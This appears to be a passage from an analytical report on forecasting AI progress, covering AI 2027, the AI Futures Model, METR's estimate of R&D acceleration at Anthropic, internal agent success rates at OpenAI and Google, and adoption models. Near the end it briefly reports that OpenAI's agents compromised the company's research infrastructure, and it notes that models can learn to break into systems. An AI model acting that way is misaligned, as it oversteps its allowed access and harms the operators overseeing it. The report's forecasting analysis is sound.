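Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, acknowledged several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Their main argument for superexponential growth is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. titotal replied that, with the model's median settings, the horizon would at some point grow from 1,000 to 10,000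 work-years in about five weeks, too short a time for computing power, data or staff to change enough to cause this.

The infinite-horizon argument is a reason to expect the curve to bend at some point, but it doesn't establish when the bend starts or how sharp it is. On the insensitivity to the starting value, Lifland said he would have thought rapid acceleration much less likely if horizons had still been very short. That view is reasonable, but the simulation didn't include it. He also conceded that he had probably tuned the parameters somewhat towards his existing beliefs, and that the large number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

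In August 2025, tdko noted that a superexponential line on an AI 2027 chart put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The best 80% horizon in April 2026 was 1.5 hours, so the line was at least 1.4 doublings too high for the end of 2025. In the exchange with titotal, Lifland had already described a chart of this kind as a simplified version of the model that left out research automation, and apologised for how the team had presented it.

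Lifland released a revised model around the time of the critique. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that praised titotal's work, credited the revision with fixing some of the problems, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

### Grading the scenario

AI 2027 contains enough numerical predictions to compare its pace with actual progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. Averaging across categories gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the 65% estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead,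 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%.

A slower pace delays later events more than earlier ones. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, as Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated. At 90%, it would run from March 2027 to April 2028.

The scenario's own authors assigned these grades, which mostly cover its ordinary trends. The scenario predicted that the feedback loop would have only a small effect in 2025, so a good score for benchmarks, revenue or data centres is weak evidence about the acceleration it is known for. Only one measure, how much AI was speeding up research, bears directly on the loop, and the February grading put its actual value at 17% of the prediction.

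### The AI Futures Model and a simpler rival

In December 2025 the team replaced its earlier work with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the research loop directly. Its main variables are the compute used for training and for experiments, the number of human researchers, how much coding AI can automate, and AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The model uses these to calculate the rate of software progress, which feeds back into AI's coding ability and taste.

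The model estimates when AI will reach a series of milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human programmers if it had to choose. A Superhuman AI Researcher makes the human researchers unnecessary as well, and superintelligence follows if the feedback loop is strong enough. The first version used the time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) an Automated Coder would need.

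The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had, mostly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

Kwa built his simpler model partly because this one was so sensitive. It has 33 parameters, and changing just one of them, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model has eight parameters and doesn't use the time horizon. Its equation for research effort is

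R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half the work doubles the labour on each task that is left, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. The fraction f follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute:

f = σ(v × (ln(CS) − ln E))

Here σ is the logistic function, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises after that. Kwa drew the parameters from ranges based on other models and on conversations with researchers. He assumed, for example, that in January 2026 AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks and software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, in most simulations, software efficiency has grown at least a thousandfold and research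 output is 300 to 3,000 times as high.

Kwa's loop can't sustain itself without new inputs. If staff and compute are fixed, a 1% rise in S raises labour per remaining task by vf%, so λ = αvf. In his ranges, α is at most 0.35 and v at most 0.67, so λ stays below 0.24, which is less than β's minimum of 0.3. The model still produces a date of 2032 because the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and compute grows 2.6-fold, with automation adding to both. Kwa deliberately made these assumptions conservative, so his date doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

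He spent only about 15 hours on the project and warned against putting much weight on the exact year. The date depends most on β and v. He also saw no way to backtest the model, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. This kind of model therefore lacks the check that Farmer and Lafond could apply to technology costs.

### How the dates moved during 2026

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. METR had revised its tasks, new models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, and he had lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

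A rough calculation suggests that the shorter doubling time mattered more than the lower requirement. Going from 1.5 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 10.4 doublings, so shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 16 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

By August the team preferred to start instead from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, because nobody could say which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would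 arrive in May 2028.

Uplift is hard to measure. A METR trial of programmers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected a large benefit were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With the other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 in August moves the Automated Coder to May 2029, and an uplift of 4 moves it to September 2027. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

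Lifland and colleagues found that extrapolating uplift, the time horizon and revenue gave similar dates, and they took this as mildly encouraging. Their overall forecasts still differed widely:

| Forecaster (August 2026) | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
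| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved about two years earlier over eight months. Three people who built a model together disagreed by more than two years on the median and by 40 years on the 90th percentile, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of parameters and from judgement about what the model omits.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

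All of these models lacked a direct measurement of how much AI was already speeding up AI development. METR published one on November 5, 2026, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

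METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

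METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted it. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

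The published trend is also open to dispute. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's scores in the earlier period were too low, or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Benchmark saturation made the estimate more uncertain.

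Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview and growth at the old rate otherwise. Anthropic's unreleased models count against this explanation because they continue the faster trend. If the slope has doubled, the next 12 months will bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate, but if capability only jumped once, they will bring one year's worth. Ho and colleagues also found in simulations that indexes like this can give false alarms.

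Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

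### What a doubling implies for research labour

If AI is making overall progress twice as fast, it must be making researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through this reasoning using only the public version of the assessment. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project.

Capability depends on both training compute and software, and METR found that compute growth had not sped up. If software normally accounts for half to two-thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause. She then assumed that labour and experiments matter equally in software research, so research output rises with the square root of labour. The speed-up therefore requires a labour uplift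 of 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12.

The squaring step depends heavily on the exponent on labour, which is 0.5 in Cotra's model but at most 0.35 in Kwa's. With Kwa's exponent, making software research 2.5 times as fast would require at least 14 times the labour, and nearly 100 times if the exponent were 0.2. If METR's estimate is right, labour probably matters more than Kwa assumed, but AI may instead have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

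The result also conflicts with Kwa's forecast for 2026. His model gives a labour uplift of a little over 2 by November with every parameter near the middle of its range, and about 7 with every parameter at its fastest value. Cotra's tenfold uplift is larger still. She means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

### Simple extrapolations and the full model

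METR's estimate also surprised the AI Futures Project. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it speeds up progress by a factor of about 2^0.8, or 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a forecast made less than three months earlier had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team. They calculated that a factor of 1.7 was five months ahead of AI 2027, whose research speed-up had seemed far too optimistic in February.

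The December 2025 model had moved the dates later by lowering the expected speed-up before full automation, and METR's finding suggests that the reduction was too large. The size of the model's error depends on where the true value falls in METR's range. At the low end, an overall acceleration of 1.3 would imply an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.2, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

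Within days, the team made new forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher, using several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of the full model:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending AI's research taste at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
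| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain acceleration | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they could underestimate the pace of progress. The method that uses staff reports could overestimate it, because people may overstate how much AI helps them. The six methods' agreement on 2027 or 2028 is weaker evidence than such agreement would normally be, because they rely heavily on recent data from one company.

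The team filtered the full model by keeping its parameter distributions and discarding every simulated history that didn't reach a speed-up of about 1.7 in November. The remaining histories give the earliest date in the table, partly because they include further automation. In most of them, AI also has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That level of skill is hard to reconcile with METR's report that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

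Filtering is a sound way to update a model whose structure is right, but the surviving histories here come from a part of the distribution that the team had considered very unlikely, and they may match the speed-up for the wrong reason. If the extra speed comes from coding help, the model could exaggerate how close AI is to replacing researchers. Adding one more observation, so that histories must show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, gives later dates because the surviving histories then accelerate less sharply. Lifland and colleagues explored several explanations for the original error but could not settle on one.

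Everyone who wrote the update now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that others have also changed their forecasts, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expecting superintelligence by 2030 and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinking that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Many people remain sceptical, and those who changed their minds were responding to the same assessment, so their agreement is little additional evidence for it.

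### Compute bottlenecks

Full automation of AI research could come soon without setting off an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, separates these two claims. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a strong update towards earlier automation, but only a moderate one towards AI progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed amount of compute. He divides the loop into three steps:

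1. More capable AI provides more research labour. Davidson thinks this step is much stronger than he used to believe, because two years' worth of progress on the index produced far more labour than he expected.
2. More labour produces more total research effort. He thinks this step is slightly stronger than he believed, because progress doubled without faster growth in training compute.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI. He raised his estimate a little, because some of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come from progress simply becoming easier.

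In the equation, the first two steps together determine λ, and the third determines β. Unless hiring or compute for experiments also grew much faster, someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should update more on the third step, since something must explain the faster progress.

The second step is the hardest to judge from current data. Kwa and Cotra both let research effort rise without limit as labour increases. A common alternative makes labour and compute complements:

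R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, extra labour runs into a limit set by compute. The table shows how far research effort rises if compute stays fixed and both inputs start at 1:

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (no limit) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| −0.15 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 102 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The AI Futures Model's median for ρ is −0.15, according to Kwa's note. With ten times the labour, the result at this value differs from the version without a limit by only 10%, and at ρ = −0.5 the difference is still within 30%. Both differences are smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate of the overall speed-up. With unlimited labour, however, research effort could rise a hundredfold at ρ = −0.15 but only fourfold at ρ = −0.5. Early data therefore hardly constrain ρ, the quantity that matters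 most later, just as they hardly constrain the ceiling of an S-curve.

Davidson finds it plausible that a shortage of compute would limit progress to several times today's pace. The recent speed-up is evidence only against a more extreme bottleneck, in which extra labour barely helps. He also suggests that many algorithmic improvements may work only at larger scales of training, in which case researchers would run out of them if training compute stopped growing. METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones. Davidson is unsure whether an intelligence explosion will follow, and is less convinced than the AI Futures Project. He expects automating AI research to make progress much faster even if progress doesn't keep accelerating.

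## Whether measured trends carry over to real work

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, as do most other trends that forecasters extend. An accurate forecast of a time horizon or a benchmark score can therefore still mislead readers about what AI can do in an office or a laboratory.

### How benchmark tasks differ from ordinary work

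METR writes its tasks so that a person or an AI needs only the instructions to begin, and a program can score the result. This makes the comparison fair, but most jobs aren't like that. Employees draw on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and code they already know, and other people judge whether their work is good enough. METR therefore warns that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

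In its original time-horizon study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, it judged the agents' results as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, and their measured performance dropped substantially. Automatic scoring can miss serious problems, such as a program that passes every test but is so badly organised that a colleague would refuse to use it.

METR has estimated time horizons in other fields and found similar exponential trends at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the trends are parallel, a field whose horizon is ten times shorter is 3.3 doublings behind, or a year at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, and one whose horizon is a hundred times shorter is two years behind. A forecast several years ahead therefore depends more on whether the growth rate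 carries over than on whether the level does.

### Tasks that need judgement

For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks from AI research that require judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

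The models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The staff found none of the designs useful, so a design can presumably clear the bar without being useful. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts have to read each answer and may disagree, so the data will accumulate slowly.

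Progress on verifiable and open-ended tasks may diverge because reinforcement learning needs a clear judgment of whether each attempt succeeded. A new research direction may take months to produce results, and even then people may disagree about whether it was a good choice. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of task, although they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. METR's results support the existence of a gap but don't establish that it is growing, because METR has no common scale for measuring progress on both.

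### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam converted models' ECI scores into METR time horizons and compared these with the length of task that agents complete on the job, both at 80% success:

| Source of the expected 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
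|---|---|---|
| ECI, matched to the models in use | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI, best models on September 1, 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The last row corresponds to an expected horizon of 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either kind of forecast implied, and concluded that the gap is widening.

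OpenAI described its method in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and published newer figures in November under the same main title. An AI classifier examines the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents and judges whether the agents succeeded. Task length is an estimate of how long a person would take, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, which probably overstates how well the agents do, because they do best on work with a clear outcome.

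The agents often needed help. Over a six-month period, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates without intervention, which are the first two rows of this table. The other two rows come from drawing METR's logistic curve through those rates, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric middle of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours):

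| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, and it doubled only about every 19 months. But the 50% horizon doubled every five months, close to METR's 3.6 months. Naam's finding that real-world progress is dramatically slower therefore depends heavily on using the 80% level.

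The 80% horizon is also less reliable here than the 50% horizon, because the curve has to be extrapolated from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the success rate on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 24, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. Measuring success rates on shorter tasks would make the 80% estimate much more reliable.

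Google's own assessment is consistent with a short internal horizon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's leading models, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

### Testing the comparison

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the ECI may not be the best measure to compare with real work. METR's tasks provide a check that doesn't use the ECI. On METR's new tasks, GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, depending on how METR fitted the curve. The same proportions would give GPT-6 Astra an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours, which is 20 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam's ratio of 33 is within that range, so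 the ECI probably isn't the cause of the gap.

The ratios of 133 and 177 are more doubtful. By the same proportions, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of 107 to 267 hours, well above what METR's new tasks suggest for recent models.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in Naam's data, but closing a 33-fold gap would take a lead of five doublings, or 18 months at METR's recent rate. The companies' public models are much closer together than that, though Anthropic may get more out of its models internally. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the estimate.

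Staff surveys also suggest a difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If the remaining 60% with agents could do the work of the whole team, the agents would multiply each person's labour by about 1.7. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12, according to Cotra. The survey questions were so different that their wording alone could explain the gap. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing success rates like OpenAI's, as Naam urges.

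The third objection, that nobody could do some of the tasks, is stronger than it may seem. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem that has no solution, or to pursue an idea that can't work. Suppose 15% of requests are like this. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With the October curve's slope, this makes the measured 80% horizon about eight times shorter than it would be on possible tasks alone, but the 50% horizon only 1.7 times shorter. If 20% of requests are impossible, an agent must complete every possible one to reach 80%, and if more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach it.

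People have completed most of METR's tasks, so the set should contain few impossible ones. The 50% horizons are therefore a better basis for comparing the two sets of tasks. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is 40 hours, 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October figures. Impossible tasks could explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

Part of the remaining gap may arise because the two organisations base task lengths on different people. METR uses the time newcomers to a project take, whereas OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time an experienced researcher there would need. If a newcomer would take three times as long, 2.2 hours becomes 6.7 hours by METR's measure, and the gap shrinks from 18-fold to sixfold.

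Task selection could bias the comparison in either direction. Researchers may give agents only tasks they expect the agents to complete, which raises the success rate. They may also delegate harder work as the agents improve, which hides progress. In a made-up example, agents succeed on 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and a fifth of their tasks are hard, so they succeed on 50% overall. Later they succeed on 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, but 70% of their tasks are now hard. Their overall success rate falls to 45%, even though they improved by 20 percentage points on both kinds of task.

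OpenAI's data contain signs of both effects. Its September report describes researchers delegating longer, higher-level tasks over time. In November, the company acknowledged that researchers were no longer delegating the same mix of tasks. Success rates may therefore have risen partly because the models improved and partly because people got better at choosing work for them. Grouping tasks by length doesn't remove this problem, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

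The gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's work is real, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original collection. At 50% success, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from a few-fold to about twentyfold. The evidence that the gap is widening quickly is much weaker, because it relies on a few months of data, a changing mix of tasks, and the success level at which the estimate is least stable.

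### Abilities that have no trend yet

Forecasters who only extend existing trends can also underestimate how much AI will change the economy. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. But Erdil expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do, where there is no useful trend to extend.

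Erdil's main example is a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. Someone who had carefully extended every trend in it would have missed the abilities that made AI important by 2025.

The same problem affects economic forecasts. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows:

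1. Language models can affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and automation is cost-effective for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
2. AI cuts labour costs on these tasks by 30%. Labour is about half of their total cost, so the total falls by 15% and productivity rises by 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%.
3. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives a gain of about 0.8%.

Most of this depends on what AI could do when economists made the estimates. If AI could affect 60% of tasks and automation were cost-effective for all of them, the same saving per task would raise output by about 11%. The estimate is reasonable for language models somewhat better than those of 2024, but a ten-year forecast also has to allow for new abilities.

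For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil uses the human brain as a reference point, as Cotra did in the biological anchors report. AI developers already have computing power and, for most tasks, training data comparable to a person's, so the remaining requirement is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes that finding one will take between 10³⁰ operations, perhaps the amount developers had already used, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. Each order of magnitude in that range is treated as equally likely. If developers' cumulative computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true probability should be significantly higher than 10% because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

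That calculation depends mostly on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, for which there is little evidence. Erdil's criticism of extrapolation has held up better, since AI has solved open mathematics problems. Erdil had also expected AI to do well at scientific reasoning, because people have much less efficient mental algorithms for it than for perception or movement. But METR's judgement tasks are part of science too, and AI still does poorly on them. A forecaster can know that new abilities will appear without knowing which ones to expect, or when.

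Naam and Erdil can both be right, since Naam's argument is mainly about tasks AI attempts today and Erdil's is about tasks it will take on later. The same forecast could overestimate how much work AI completes in 2027 and underestimate the range of work it does in 2035.

### Drawing conclusions about work, research and risk

To turn a time-horizon forecast into a claim about work, a forecaster must estimate how the horizon differs on that work and how fast the difference is changing. A rough estimate is possible from OpenAI's data. Its agents' 50% horizon of 2.2 hours in October 2026 was 4.2 doublings short of a work week. They would finish half of week-long research tasks without help in January 2028 if their horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or in July 2028 if it doubled every five. GPT-6 Astra reached a work-week horizon on METR's tasks 16 to 22 months before those dates. The estimate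 applies to tasks that researchers at an AI company choose to delegate, and it would be a poor guide to law or nursing.

Claims about research need evidence on the parts of research that agents don't do. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. In August, high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what its agents produced. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the division of labour is already changing.

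More AI output also means more checking. OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-generated mathematics manuscripts on October 7, the day after publishing them, because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others. A longer time horizon is good evidence that the well-specified parts of research will speed up, but showing that research as a whole is speeding up requires measuring its results. METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to doing this, but its main public evidence is an index of benchmarks.

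A short average horizon on everyday work offers little reassurance about risk. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. By the rough calculation above, the agents' 80% horizon on ordinary research tasks was then about 15 minutes. Models can learn to break into computer systems the same way they learn programming, because success is easy to verify. An attacker may also need to succeed only once. An agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model fails some tasks every time, so repeated attempts help less than this calculation implies.

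Handing critical work to an AI without supervision requires far more than 80% reliability. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

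## Spread and growth models applied to AI adoption and risk

AI's economic effects and harms depend on how many people use it and for what, as well as what it can do. Marketing researchers have long forecast the spread of new products with equations much like those for epidemics. Forecasters now use the same equations, along with simple exponentials, to forecast AI's adoption, hacking ability and harm.

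### Adoption as a kind of epidemic

In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published what became the standard model of how a new product spreads:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who already have the product. Each of the others adopts it independently at a rate p and copies existing adopters at a rate qF. If p is zero, the model is the logistic equation, which also describes an epidemic in which nobody recovers, with adopters as the infected and q as the infection rate. If p is positive, adoption can start with no existing adopters.

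Adoption is fastest at time ln(q/p)/(p + q). With p = 0.01 and q = 0.5 per year, this happens after 7.7 years, when 49% of eventual adopters have the product. As *Too Human to Model* (2025) explains, raising p brings the inflection point forward, and raising q makes the later part of the curve steeper.

To forecast the number of adopters, a forecaster multiplies F by the size of the market, which, like other ceilings, is hard to estimate early. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) tested a Bass curve on data it had not been fitted to. The curve's forecasts of new adopters were off by 47% on average, compared with 16% for a detailed model of households' choices. The paper attributes the curve's error to early-stage data that did not yet show an S-shape.

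Data on AI use by firms have the same problem. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024 and 9.7% in August 2025. A logistic curve fitted to the first two figures, with a ceiling of 100%, gives 19% for August 2025, about twice the reported share.

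The survey also asked firms whether they expected to use AI six months later. Their answers in early 2024 implied that about 6.6% of firms would be using it by the autumn, and the actual share was about 6%. This is a rare adoption forecast with a known outcome. The predicted level was nearly right, but adoption rose only about half as much as firms had expected.

A longer series doesn't determine the ceiling either. Logistic curves with ceilings of 100% and 30% can both pass exactly through the figures for September 2023 and August 2025. They forecast 15.5% and 14.2% a year later, but 50% and 26% in October 2029. The one-year forecasts are also hard to check, because in late 2025 the bureau broadened its question to cover any business function, and the reported share jumped from about 10% to about 17%. The new definition changed the figure more than a year of growth would have, as also happened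 with the AIDS figures.

*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds only a few quantitative models of how AI spreads. Its examples include a Bass model of AI patents and an epidemic-type model of more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Researchers used these models mainly to explain adoption patterns, so there are few forecasts to check against outcomes.

Even an accurate forecast of how many firms adopt AI would omit important differences in how they use it. In the Bass model, a firm with one occasional user counts the same as a firm that has reorganised its work around AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on data from ChatGPT, finds that firms that have adopted AI differ widely in how many employees use it, how intensively they use it and for which tasks.

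### Time horizons for hacking

Researchers have fitted exponentials to several abilities that could cause harm, and METR's time-horizon method works for hacking with little change. In July 2025, a software engineer tested models on five sets of security tasks as a hobby project (Peters, 2025). The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software tasks, and the horizon for security tasks was doubling roughly every five months.

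Peters projected that the horizon would reach a full week in a little over five years. That was slower than the fitted trend, which reaches a 40-hour week in 3.6 years and a 168-hour week in 4.5.

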